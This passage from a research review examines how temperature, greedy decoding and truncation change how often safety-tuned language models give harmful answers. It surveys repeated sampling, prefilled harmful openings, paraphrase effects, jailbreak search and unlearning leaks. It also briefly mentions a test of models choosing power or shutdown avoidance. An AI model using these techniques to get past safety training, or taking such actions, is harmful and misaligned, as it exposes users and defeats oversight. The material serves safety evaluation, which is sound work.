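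Howard and colleagues also used truncation at T = 2.0, where they drew ten answers to each request that a model had refused under greedy decoding. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of those requests received at least one coherent answer that wasn't a refusal. Not all of these answers were harmful, because about half of the full set of prompts were benign requests that a model should answer.

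### Reasoning models and fine-tuned models

Reasoning models write long chains of thought, which give sampling many more chances to change the outcome. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested two small reasoning models trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1. They report that safety fell as the temperature rose, while changing p or k made no significant difference. For the smaller model, R1-7B, the share of requests that got five safe answers out of five dropped from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2.

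The share of requests that get five safe answers out of five can fall even if the average share of safe answers doesn't change. Suppose a model always answers half of its requests safely and the other half unsafely. Then 50% of its answers are safe, and 50% of requests get five safe answers. If every request instead had a 50% chance of a safe answer each time, the average would still be 50%, but only about 3% of requests would get five safe answers. Jiang and colleagues also plotted the average and describe safety as declining overall, but part of the drop they quote for R1-7B could come just from answers to the same request switching between safe and unsafe.

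They also compared greedy decoding with the developers' recommended settings for twelve reasoning models, on a benchmark of requests that violate usage policies. Seven models gave a larger share of safe answers when sampled. R1's share rose from 84.7% under greedy decoding to 93.7% at T = 1. This is weak evidence that sampling is safer, because the greedy runs used all 310 requests and the sampled runs used only 60 of them. But the results don't support the idea that greedy decoding is a safe default.

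Two models can also respond differently to the same change in temperature. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B further on everyday instructions with no safety content, which made both much more likely to answer harmful requests. They then compared T = 0 with T = 0.7, using min-p at 0.1, on 440 SORRY-Bench requests. The higher temperature always raised the average rate of harmful answers from the Llama-based models but had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based ones.

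Fraser and colleagues trained five versions of each model that differed only in the random seed, and the results for individual versions overlapped between the two temperatures. A team that trained only one Llama model could therefore have concluded that temperature had no effect, or the opposite effect. In the most extreme case, the rate of harmful answers ranged from 73% to 82% across versions trained on the same data for the same time.

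### Why cooling can go either way

In a few results, harmful answers were more common at lower temperatures. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, also tested plain requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 16% of them at T = 0 and 12% at both T = 0.7 and T = 1.0. Gemma 3 1B gave harmful answers to 8%, 7% and 7% at the same temperatures. Differences this small may be chance, but there is also a systematic reason to expect them.

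Lowering the temperature makes a model more consistent, whether it tends to refuse or to comply. Suppose a single token determines whether a model refuses or complies. If it complies with a request 30% of the time at T = 1, it does so 15.5% of the time at T = 0.5 and never under greedy decoding. If it complies 70% of the time at T = 1, these figures become 84.5% and 100%.

Now take a benchmark of 100 requests. The model always refuses 90 of them and is uncertain about the other ten, complying with each either 30% or 70% of the time at T = 1. The average harmful rate then depends on the mix:

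| Requests at 30% | Requests at 70% | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 4.2% | 3.6% | 3% |
| 5 | 5 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5% |
| 3 | 7 | 5.8% | 6.4% | 7% |

The same cooling lowers the average in the top row, leaves it alone in the middle one and raises it in the bottom one. But in all three, cooling reduces flips. Two answers to the same uncertain request disagree 42% of the time at T = 1, 26% of the time at T = 0.5 and never under greedy decoding. This could explain why the studies agree on flips and disagree on average harm. (Refusals that split their probability between many openings, as in an earlier example, are another way for cooling to raise the risk.)

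The same arithmetic suggests why, for a model that firmly refuses most harmful requests, raising the temperature above 1 can change the average more than lowering it below 1. Suppose the model complies with each of the other 90 requests 1% of the time at T = 1, instead of never. Together they add 0.9 percentage points to the average, so lowering the temperature can reduce their contribution by at most 0.9 points. At T = 1.3 the model would comply with each of them 2.8% of the time, and at T = 2 it would comply 9.1% of the time, which would raise the average by more than 7 points.

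If a refusal had a probability of 97.2% and a compliant opening had the other 2.8%, nucleus sampling at 0.9 would remove the compliant opening. The OLMo sweep used this setting throughout, so refusals this firm can't explain the jump in harmful answers at T = 1.3. The extra harmful answers presumably came from requests where the refusal was less certain or where the text changed course later. The judge may also have mislabeled some responses as harmful, since garbled text is hard to label.

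### Incoherent and unfinished answers

In the OLMo sweep, the share of answers that SORRY-Bench's own judge rated harmful fell from 15.6% at T = 1.0 to zero at T = 1.6. Latif and colleagues attribute this to degenerate output, not to safer behaviour. A string of unrelated words is harmless, but it isn't a refusal. Over the same range, the harmful share rose from 3.4% to 5.7% on SORRY-Bench when judged by Haiku, and from 2.0% to 7.5% on AILuminate when judged by Llama Guard.

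If a judge labels all incoherent text as safe, then

measured harmful rate = (share of answers that are coherent) × (harmful rate among coherent answers)

A setting at which 30% of answers are coherent and 10% of those are harmful scores 3%. If truncation then made every answer coherent without changing the model's tendency to comply, the score would rise to 10%, making the tighter setting look more dangerous.

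Larsen suggests that incoherence may also explain why compliance was lowest at T = 1.0. This is possible because those runs used no truncation, but Larsen did not measure coherence. The OLMo model showed no comparable drop by T = 1.0, though it used nucleus sampling, which helps keep output coherent. Alternatively, the models may have usually complied with some requests, such as those for copyrighted material, and sampling made them refuse these more often. Telling the two explanations apart would require separate counts of refusals, harmful answers and incoherent answers.

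Answers that stop too early cause a similar problem. Researchers often limit the length of answers to save computation, and if a model opens with warnings, its answer may be cut off before the harmful part. Kaya's experiment limited answers to 128 tokens. An automatic judge found harm in an estimated 21.1% of one model's answers, but Kaya labelled a sample by hand and estimated 38.3%. Their labels differed on 27.9% of the cut-off answers and 12.9% of the rest. The judge tended to count an answer as harmful only if it contained the harmful content, while Kaya also counted answers that had clearly begun to deliver it.

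### Differences between judges

Judges disagree about complete answers too. Larsen had two models label the same 35,005 answers, and they agreed on 89.1% of them. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 8.3% as full compliance and Llama 3.1 70B labelled 5.6%. This gap of 2.7 points is larger than any difference between temperatures up to 1.0 in Haiku 4.5's labels for the OLMo model. When Larsen kept only the answers on which the judges agreed, the flip rate across all settings fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, so flips are partly a matter of labelling. (The drop doesn't measure judge error exactly, because borderline answers are also the ones most likely to vary.)

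A judge model can even label identical answers differently. Under greedy decoding, Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer all five times to 154 of Larsen's requests, but Claude, the judge, gave mixed labels to the answers for nine of them. Claude was running at its default temperature of 1.0, so sampling noise in its labels probably made the tested model look less stable than it was.

The choice of judge can also change which model looks safer. In Latif and colleagues' wider comparison, with Haiku as the judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave harmful answers to 3.4% of SORRY-Bench requests and Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to 5.7%. With the benchmark's own judge, the rates were 17.0% for GPT-5.5 and 13.1% for the small model. The two judges follow different rules about what counts as harmful, so their absolute rates aren't comparable.

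Jiang and colleagues checked four automatic judging methods against human labels on 272 answers from reasoning models. Matching stock refusal phrases was right 70.2% of the time, and Llama Guard, the best method, 88.2%. Such errors matter less for a sweep if they are the same at every setting. A judge that wrongly flags 3% of safe answers at every temperature inflates every rate by about the same amount, so the settings can still be compared. But temperature changes the wording, length and coherence of the answers, and these changes cause judging errors. Phrase matching, for example, may miss an unusually worded refusal at a high temperature and count it as compliance.

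### What the samples are too small to show

Most of these sweeps use a few hundred requests, with one or a handful of answers to each. At T = 1.0 with nucleus sampling, Haiku judged 15 of the OLMo model's 436 answers on SORRY-Bench harmful, or 3.4%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.1% to 5.6%, which covers every SORRY-Bench result from Haiku at temperatures up to 1.0. An ordinary test on separate samples would need about 6,400 answers at each setting to reliably detect a real difference between 3.0% and 3.9%. A small sweep can therefore show a roughly constant rate even if the settings have a modest effect in either direction.

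Rare harmful answers are even harder to detect. If every request had a query risk of one in 10,000, a sweep of 436 answers would contain no harmful ones about 96% of the time, the same result as if truncation had cut that risk to zero. Larsen's twenty answers per request are better, but at a steady 1% risk they would still include no harmful answer about 82% of the time. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Llama 3.1 8B at T = 1.0 gave at least one harmful answer to 12% of requests when sampled once per request and to 71% when sampled 1,000 times.

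## Are the harmful answers that greedy decoding never shows still there?

A safety-tuned model that refuses a request under greedy decoding usually still assigns a small probability to harmful answers, and they turn up if someone samples enough times. Greedy decoding keeps those answers from appearing for that exact prompt. But rewording the request can make a harmful answer thousands of times more likely, so safety still depends on how users word their requests.

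### Ten thousand answers to the same request

Angell and colleagues tested five safety-tuned models on 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful questions, without any tricks to get around refusals. Each model answered every request once under greedy decoding and 10,000 times at a temperature of 1. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and answers that scored 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

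| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, that is 5 requests under greedy decoding and about 232 under repeated sampling.

The number of samples also changed which model looked safer. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B tied under greedy decoding. With a few hundred samples per request, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples. This can happen when one model has a moderate risk on a few requests and the other has a tiny risk on many. Suppose model A has a query risk of 1% on 20% of the requests, model B has a query risk of 0.02% on 70% of them, and both have zero risk on the rest. After 100 samples,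 A has given a harmful answer to about 13% of the requests and B to about 1%. After 10,000 samples, the figures are 20% for A and 61% for B.

The 74.0% is a share of requests, not the rate of harmful answers. If all the requests that only sampling exposed had a query risk of one in 5,000, they would add about 0.015 percentage points to the average risk. By comparison, greedy decoding gives a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests every time. Switching to greedy decoding could therefore eliminate harmful answers to hundreds of requests while barely changing the average rate, which would fit the flat averages in most sweeps.

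Sampling 10,000 times also gives the judge 10,000 chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests that got only safe answers would seem to have a harmful one. The result for Olmo limits this worry somewhat. Even if every harmful label for Olmo were a mistake, the judge would be wrong only about once in 50,000 answers, though its error rate could be higher for other models. At least some of the harmful answers are real. Angell and colleagues print two answers from Llama 3.1 8B to a request about forging identity documents. One is a one-line refusal, and the other offers "general information", warns that forgery is illegal and then begins to list steps.

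### Comparisons with fewer samples

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap with only eight samples per prompt. The prompts included requests disguised as stories or role-play, which are harder for a model to refuse.

| Model | Harmful greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in eight | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15 |
| Vicuna 7B | 52% | 70% | 18 |
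| Mistral 7B | 30% | 55% | 25 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19% | 45% | 26 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 13% | 40% | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 32% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 25 |

These numbers are weak evidence. They are suspiciously regular, and the caption's statement of the main finding begins "In our simulations". The text describes DeepSeek-R1-Distill as high-risk even under greedy decoding in one place, and as almost safe under greedy decoding in another. A worked example treats the first of 16 random samples as the greedy answer.

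The share of the eight-sample risk that greedy decoding misses rises from 20% for Phi-2 to 89% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill. From this, Joshi and colleagues also conclude that more capable models have more hidden risk. But the difference between eight-sample risk and greedy risk hardly changes across the last five models. The share rises mainly because greedy risk falls, and eight-sample risk falls too.

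Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, drew 1,024 answers to a harmful request from each of three open models. For all three, the average harmfulness score was higher than the greedy answer's score. This is unsurprising, because the greedy score was close to zero and the average could hardly have been lower. More usefully, they calculated an upper limit on the query risk of each of 100 harmful requests, and found that greedy decoding made all three models look safer than they were.

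### One token away from a memorised passage

Greedy decoding can miss text that a model is quite likely to write. This is easier to see with memorised text, because researchers know the exact passage they are looking for and can calculate its probability directly, without a judge.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, gave Pythia 12B the first 50 tokens of a text from its training data and checked whether it would write the next 50. Greedy decoding got the first 36 right. The next correct token ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different one and the text diverged from the original. If the model had chosen the correct token there, all the remaining correct tokens would have ranked first. Top-k sampling with k = 40 and T = 1 reproduces all 50 tokens 16.2% of the time.

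If one attempt succeeds with probability s, the number of attempts needed to see the passage at least once with probability p is

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − s)

With s = 0.162, four attempts give a better than even chance of producing the passage at least once, and 14 give more than a 90% chance. A standard test with greedy decoding would still record the passage as not memorised.

Ordinary truncation wouldn't exclude the passage either. Since the whole passage has a probability of 16.2% under top-k, the second-ranked token must have at least that probability at its step. The top-ranked token therefore has a probability below 0.9, so nucleus sampling at 0.9 keeps both. Only greedy decoding, or a setting strict enough to keep only the top-ranked token at that step, makes the passage impossible.

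The same problem affects "unlearning", further training meant to make a model forget particular text, often for privacy or copyright reasons. Scholten and colleagues examined a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. With greedy decoding, the training appeared to have worked. When they sampled repeatedly, the upper limit on the probability of a correct answer was above 10% for 38% of their questions. The limit is cautious, so the true probabilities are probably lower.

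*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the most revealing of k answers discloses on average. Across three benchmarks, this average rose sharply with k for almost every unlearning method tested. The researchers explain the leaks much as Hayes and colleagues explain the missed passage. Greedy decoding avoids one early token, but once sampling picks that token, the model completes the answer it was trained to forget with high confidence.

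One of their example questions is about the new number of a bus route formerly numbered 666. Under greedy decoding, the unlearned models wrote irrelevant text, such as a disclaimer about the BBC. The correct number, 669, appeared in the most revealing of 64 answers, even at a temperature of 0.2. But it also appeared in the most revealing of 64 answers from a model retrained without the forgotten text, which may have guessed it because the question contains a similar number. In such tests, a leak is therefore good evidence of leftover memory only if it happens more often than in a model that never saw the text.

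Training can reduce these hidden probabilities. Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled answers from the model throughout unlearning and added the most revealing ones to the material it had to forget. On a benchmark of questions about invented authors, the resulting model leaked almost nothing in up to 128 samples per question. Scholten and colleagues instead trained the model to be nearly deterministic on the forgotten topic. Reisizadeh and colleagues object that a model should keep its variety and still never produce the sensitive tokens. Both methods change the probabilities the network computes, which no decoding setting does.

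### Estimating a risk too small to count

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and it still says little about a query risk of one in a million. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activity so that it refused less often. They then drew answers from the unsafe version and corrected for how much more likely it was to give them:

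estimated query risk = (1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) × P(yᵢ) / Q(yᵢ)

Here y₁ to yₖ are the k sampled answers, h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, P is the answer's probability under the original model, and Q is its probability under the unsafe version.

Suppose the original model has only one harmful answer, with a probability of one in 10,000, and the unsafe version gives it one time in five. Among 1,000 answers from the unsafe version, about 200 will be harmful. Each counts for 0.0001 / 0.2, or 0.0005, so the estimate is 200 × 0.0005 / 1,000, or one in 10,000, which matches the original model's probability. If we sampled 1,000 answers from the original model instead, we would see no harmful one about 90% of the time.

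The estimate is correct on average as long as the unsafe version can produce every harmful answer that the original can. To guarantee this, Angell and colleagues allow mixing some of the original model's probabilities into the unsafe version's. A single run can still come out too low if it misses one kind of harmful answer. With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed with the counts from 10,000 ordinary samples. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in reply to leading but harmless questions, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest. It requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

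In principle, one could also use the same batch of answers to measure the effect of a truncation rule. Replacing P with each answer's probability under nucleus sampling would give the query risk at that setting. Any harmful answer that contained a removed token would add nothing to that risk.

### The same request in other words

Angell and colleagues then asked Grok 3, a model from xAI, to reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each. The rewrites were ordinary paraphrases, not attempts to trick the model. Even so, they often changed the query risk by several orders of magnitude. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes:

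| Model | Query risk, original wording | Query risk, riskiest of 25 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | about 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

For Phi-4 and Qwen, the riskiest rewrite asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread", which is the same question in different words.

These are the worst of 25 rewrites, so a typical paraphrase has a smaller effect. The lowest estimates are uncertain, because even 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to check a risk of one in a million. Some rewrites were also milder than the originals. In one request, a customer wanted to "trick" a shop into giving a refund, and the rewrite left that word out. But ordinary sampling confirmed that the riskiest rewrites were more dangerous than the originals. On a subset of 100 requests with 100 samples each, the share of requests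 with at least one harmful answer rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 17% to 64% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

This evidence is indirect for an operator who uses greedy decoding, because the rewrites' risks come from sampling and a query risk of 19% doesn't determine the greedy answer. If a single token decides whether Phi-4 refuses, greedy decoding refuses both the original request and the rewrite every time. A temperature of 0.5 lowers the risk to about one in a trillion for the original but only to 5% for the rewrite. If a further change of wording raised the harmful token's probability above 50%, greedy decoding would switch from always refusing to always complying.

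Greedy decoding prevents the harmful answers that sampling would occasionally give to the original request, but it doesn't remove the model's tendency to produce them, which isn't tied to one wording. When a greedy test produces no harmful answers, it also can't show whether a prompt's harmful answer has a one-in-a-trillion chance or is nearly as likely as the refusal.

### Chance moves to the prompts

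With greedy decoding, each prompt's risk of getting a harmful answer is either 0 or 100%, so the overall rate of harmful answers is the share of incoming prompts whose greedy answer is harmful.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran three very small models at temperature zero on random inputs, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or unconnected English words, and studied how often each model would output a particular token. To find the true frequencies, they ran about 4.3 billion inputs for each model and type of input. They selected tokens that appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. A deterministic model can therefore still have extremely rare outputs, because the inputs that cause them are rare.

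They next tried to estimate those frequencies from only 65,536 runs of the model, too few to find most of the tokens by chance. Importance sampling worked best. It searched for inputs that make the token more likely and corrected for how unusual those inputs are. Another approach fitted a probability distribution to the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to the rare case. It was less accurate, but better than plain sampling.

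Importance sampling depends on finding an example of the event it estimates, which is a weakness in safety testing. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest targets the search often finds no example, and the estimate falls to zero. Wu and Hilton illustrate the problem with a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to calculate. Likewise, a failed search for a dangerous prompt doesn't show that none exists.

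Wu and Hilton give two reasons to care about behaviour too rare to appear in training. A deployed model may receive far more inputs than it did in training, and rare inputs may become common. Greedy decoding addresses neither problem. However, their experiments don't closely resemble real harm, because they covered only single tokens, which a filter could easily block, and used random strings as inputs rather than requests a person would write.

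### Forecasting the worst prompts

If the danger lies in rare prompts, an operator would want to know how bad the worst prompt in a large deployment will be. Angell and colleagues show how to estimate this from a test set. If F is the share of prompts with a query risk no higher than some threshold, the probability that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is

1 − Fⁿ

If 99.9% of prompts are below the threshold, a batch of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one above it. Estimates from 30% of the rewritten requests reliably predicted the results for the other 70%. But this calculation isn't much use for prompts worse than any in the test set.

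Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate beyond the test set. They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, where the largest values often follow a regular pattern even if the rest of the data doesn't. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces the unwanted behaviour.
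2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier prompts.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the point where S(ψ) = 1/n, which gives the score expected for the worst of n prompts.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a risk of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a risk of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that it shrinks by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The forecast risk is about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and one in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would probably have found no harmful answers.

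Jones and colleagues tested this on prompts asking Anthropic's Claude models about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of several thousand on average.

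For most of these tests, p was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little computation but ignores every other way of giving the same information. A smaller experiment sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a revealing keyword, with an average error of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. The importance sampling estimates from Angell and colleagues could replace the fixed-sentence probabilities and would take less computation than repeated sampling.

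In the same work, Jones and colleagues found that the chance of at least one harmful answer across many prompts could be high even when no single prompt was likely to produce one. This happens in the earlier example of a million daily queries, each with a one-in-a-million risk. Greedy decoding would remove that risk as long as none of the greedy answers is harmful.

Another experiment by Jones and colleagues bears on that condition. They wrote questions with two possible actions, one of which would give the model more power, protect it from shutdown or copy it to another computer. They then generated 100,000 system prompts, the instructions an operator gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. With only two options, greedy decoding picks the bad action whenever its probability is above 50%. They used test sets in which no system prompt had led to the bad action under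 greedy decoding, and forecast how many would in a larger set. Their forecasts were off by about a factor of ten on average, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was off by a factor of more than 10,000. The probabilities that greedy decoding hides on tested prompts can therefore give some indication of what it will do on untested ones.

These forecasts all assume that future prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts. Users who get a refusal may reword their prompts until they get an answer, which would make the riskiest prompts much more common than they are in the test set.

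## Can adversarial prompts or new settings bring them back?

In many safety-tuned models, looser sampling settings can make harmful answers possible again, and adversarial prompts, designed to get past a model's refusals, can produce them even under greedy decoding. Safety training often changes little beyond the first few tokens of an answer, so a model that has begun a harmful answer is likely to continue it. Models whose safety training reaches further into the answer are much more resistant.

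### Refusals a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named this problem shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama 2 7B Chat, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then gave base models the opening words of a refusal and let the models write the rest. The table shows how many of the answers GPT-4 judged harmful.

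| Model | No opening supplied | "I apologize, but I cannot" supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base | 68.6% | 2.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, safety-tuned | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 7B, base | 85.4% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 7B, safety-tuned | 2.1% | 0% |

Base models can already continue a refusal, because refusals in ordinary text are rarely followed by help. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making a refusal's opening words likely. Qi and colleagues found signs of this when they compared the tuned and base models' next-token distributions along harmful answers. The distributions differed far more over the first few tokens than later.

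In the extreme case, training gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0 but leaves each later token at 1, given the tokens before it. The model then never samples the answer on its own, but always completes it if the first token gets into the text some other way. Llama 2 7B Chat showed a weaker form of this. It went on to give harmful content 42.1% of the time after five tokens of a harmful answer were in place, and 57.0% of the time after 40.

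Part of the cause is the training data, because people who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that always refuses from the first token never produces the later harmful tokens that training could penalise.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give a mathematical reason why learning can concentrate on the start of an answer in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. When a model trains on example answers, the push on the correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model already gives that token. An unexpected refusal word with P = 0.02 gets a push of 0.98, while a predictable later word with P = 0.9 gets 0.1. Lyu and colleagues prove that learning concentrates on the opening if P approaches 1 later in the answer. In the two Llama base models they measured,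 P rose sharply after the first few tokens but stayed well below 1, so the real effect is probably weaker than in the theorem.

They also found that an answer can turn harmful after a long stretch of refusal, so the opening isn't the only weak point. In one answer, Llama 3.1 first declines to write a thread calling global warming a hoax, then writes it.

It is less certain how far the idea extends. *ShallowDefend* (2026) calls current safety training "known to be shallow", but *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cautions that the evidence comes from selected models and doesn't show that safety as a whole is just an added filter.

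Reasoning models can consider a request before they answer it, but this may protect them less than it seems to. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open reasoning models. A simple classifier could predict whether a model would refuse from its internal activity at the first token of its thinking, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%. The researchers also stopped the thinking a fifth of the way through and drew several answers from that point. The answers agreed about as often as they would if each had a 95% chance of one outcome and a 5% chance of the other. Most of the sampling steps in a long chain of thought therefore come after the outcome is nearly settled.

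Some models behave differently. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in reasoning models with poor safety scores, the internal refusal signal stayed high through most of the thinking, then dropped in the last few tokens before the answer.

### When the context favours compliance

Truncation works well on a firm refusal because the compliant opening is so unlikely, but the probability of that opening depends on the prompt. Suppose a model has only two possible openings, a refusal with a probability of 99.9% and a compliant one with 0.1%, and the opening determines the rest of the answer. The table shows how the query risk changes when a different prompt multiplies the odds of compliance.

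| Odds of compliance | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0 | 0 |
| 100 times higher | 9% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 500 times higher | 33% | 20% | 33% | 0 |
| 2,000 times higher | 67% | 80% | 67% | 100% |
| 10,000 times higher | 91% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

Nucleus sampling gives complete protection until the compliant opening reaches a probability of 10%, and no protection after that. By the last row, it removes the refusal instead. Greedy decoding protects up to a higher probability but fails just as abruptly. Probability changes this large are realistic, since ordinary paraphrases raised some query risks by even larger factors in experiments by Angell and colleagues.

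Prompts that don't state their harmful aim openly can have a similar effect. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested two versions of a small reasoning model with extra safety training. Both gave only safe responses when the harmful request appeared directly in the text. When they had to work out the aim from scattered pieces, 18% of one version's responses and 45% of the other's were unsafe.

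### Searching for an answer that settings allow

Sampling can miss a harmful answer that a given setting still allows. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, built a program that searches for such answers directly. They call its task the jailbreak oracle problem, a jailbreak being a harmful answer that gets past a model's safety training. For a given model, prompt and decoding settings, the question is whether any harmful answer y satisfies

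P(y) ≥ ε × L(n)

Here n is the number of tokens in y, and L(n) is the average probability of the first n tokens of an answer sampled under the same settings. The threshold has to fall as n grows because almost every long answer has a tiny probability. Lin and colleagues estimated L(n) from harmless prompts and set ε to one in 10,000.

They ran the search on 128 harmful requests, for up to ten minutes per request, using default or standardised sampling settings for each of eight open models. For comparison, they drew ordinary samples until they had processed as many tokens as the search.

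| Model | Requests with a harmful answer found by sampling | Found by the search |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 14.1% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.9% | 7.0% |

By default, Llama 3.1 8B uses nucleus sampling at 0.9 with a temperature of 0.6. When Lin and colleagues switched the model to top-k sampling, their search found harmful answers for more than 90% of the requests, whether k was 5, 10 or 20. Unlike nucleus sampling, top-k leaves other continuations for the search to try even where the model gives a refusal a high probability.

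The 90% is the share of requests for which a harmful answer was reachable, not the share of answers that would be harmful. The formula sets the threshold for a single answer at 1/10,000 of the probability of a typical answer of the same length, although Lin and colleagues describe their ε as corresponding to jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 generations. If a typical 100-token answer has a probability of one in 80 million, as in the earlier example with a branching factor of 1.2, the threshold is one in 800 billion. The query risk could be much higher, because it adds up the probabilities of all harmful answers, including many rewordings of the same one.

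A search can therefore find harmful answers to most requests even though most sweeps found only small differences in the average harmful rate. Suppose top-k sampling allows a compliant opening with a probability of one in 1,000 on 90% of requests, and the text that follows is as likely as typical text. Each of those harmful answers would be ten times as likely as the threshold requires, so the search could find one for 90% of requests. The average harmful rate would rise by only 0.09 percentage points, which is far too small to detect in a sweep of a few hundred answers.

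Some of the harmful answers were outside the tail. When Lin and colleagues raised ε to 1, the search still found harmful answers for 12.5% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B under its default settings. Each of these answers was at least as likely as a typical answer of its length. With ε at one in 100 million, the share was 31.25%.

The low numbers are hard to interpret because many searches ran out of time, and a timeout doesn't show that a request is safe. For Llama 3.1 8B under its default settings, the program found a harmful answer for 31 requests, timed out on 89, and finished without finding one for only eight. For Llama 3.1 70B, the corresponding numbers were 17, 53 and 58.

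For 30 of the 128 requests, Llama 3.1 8B seemed safe under its default settings but not under any of the alternatives. Lin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overfitted to the default settings. But with more time, the search might have found harmful answers to some of those requests under the default too. The choice of judge adds further uncertainty, because the researchers tried several and chose the one that led to the most discoveries. This could favour a judge that raises more false alarms.

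Repeating a request can also expose harmful answers that a single try misses. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 7B 50 plain harmful requests at a temperature of 0.8, with top-k at 40 and nucleus sampling at 0.9. Their stricter judge flagged no harmful answers when the model answered each request once. When the model answered each one 100 times, half of the requests got at least one flagged answer. A 0.7% chance of harm per answer would be enough to produce that result, yet a single round of 50 answers would then contain no harmful ones about 70% of the time. Some of the outputs were incoherent or off topic, and judging 5,000 answers leaves more room for false alarms. Even so, the result suggests that top-k and nucleus sampling together didn't remove the harmful answers.

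### Strong prompts and low temperatures

Low temperature was already a poor defence against strong adversarial prompts in 2023. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 32 harmful requests and labelled the answers by hand. They repeated the test at a temperature of 1 for the three most effective types of adversarial prompt, drawing five answers to each.

| Type of prompt | Harmful answers at T = 0 | Harmful answers at T = 1 |
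|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 94% | 84% |
| Second strongest | 75% | 76% |
| Third strongest | 69% | 74% |

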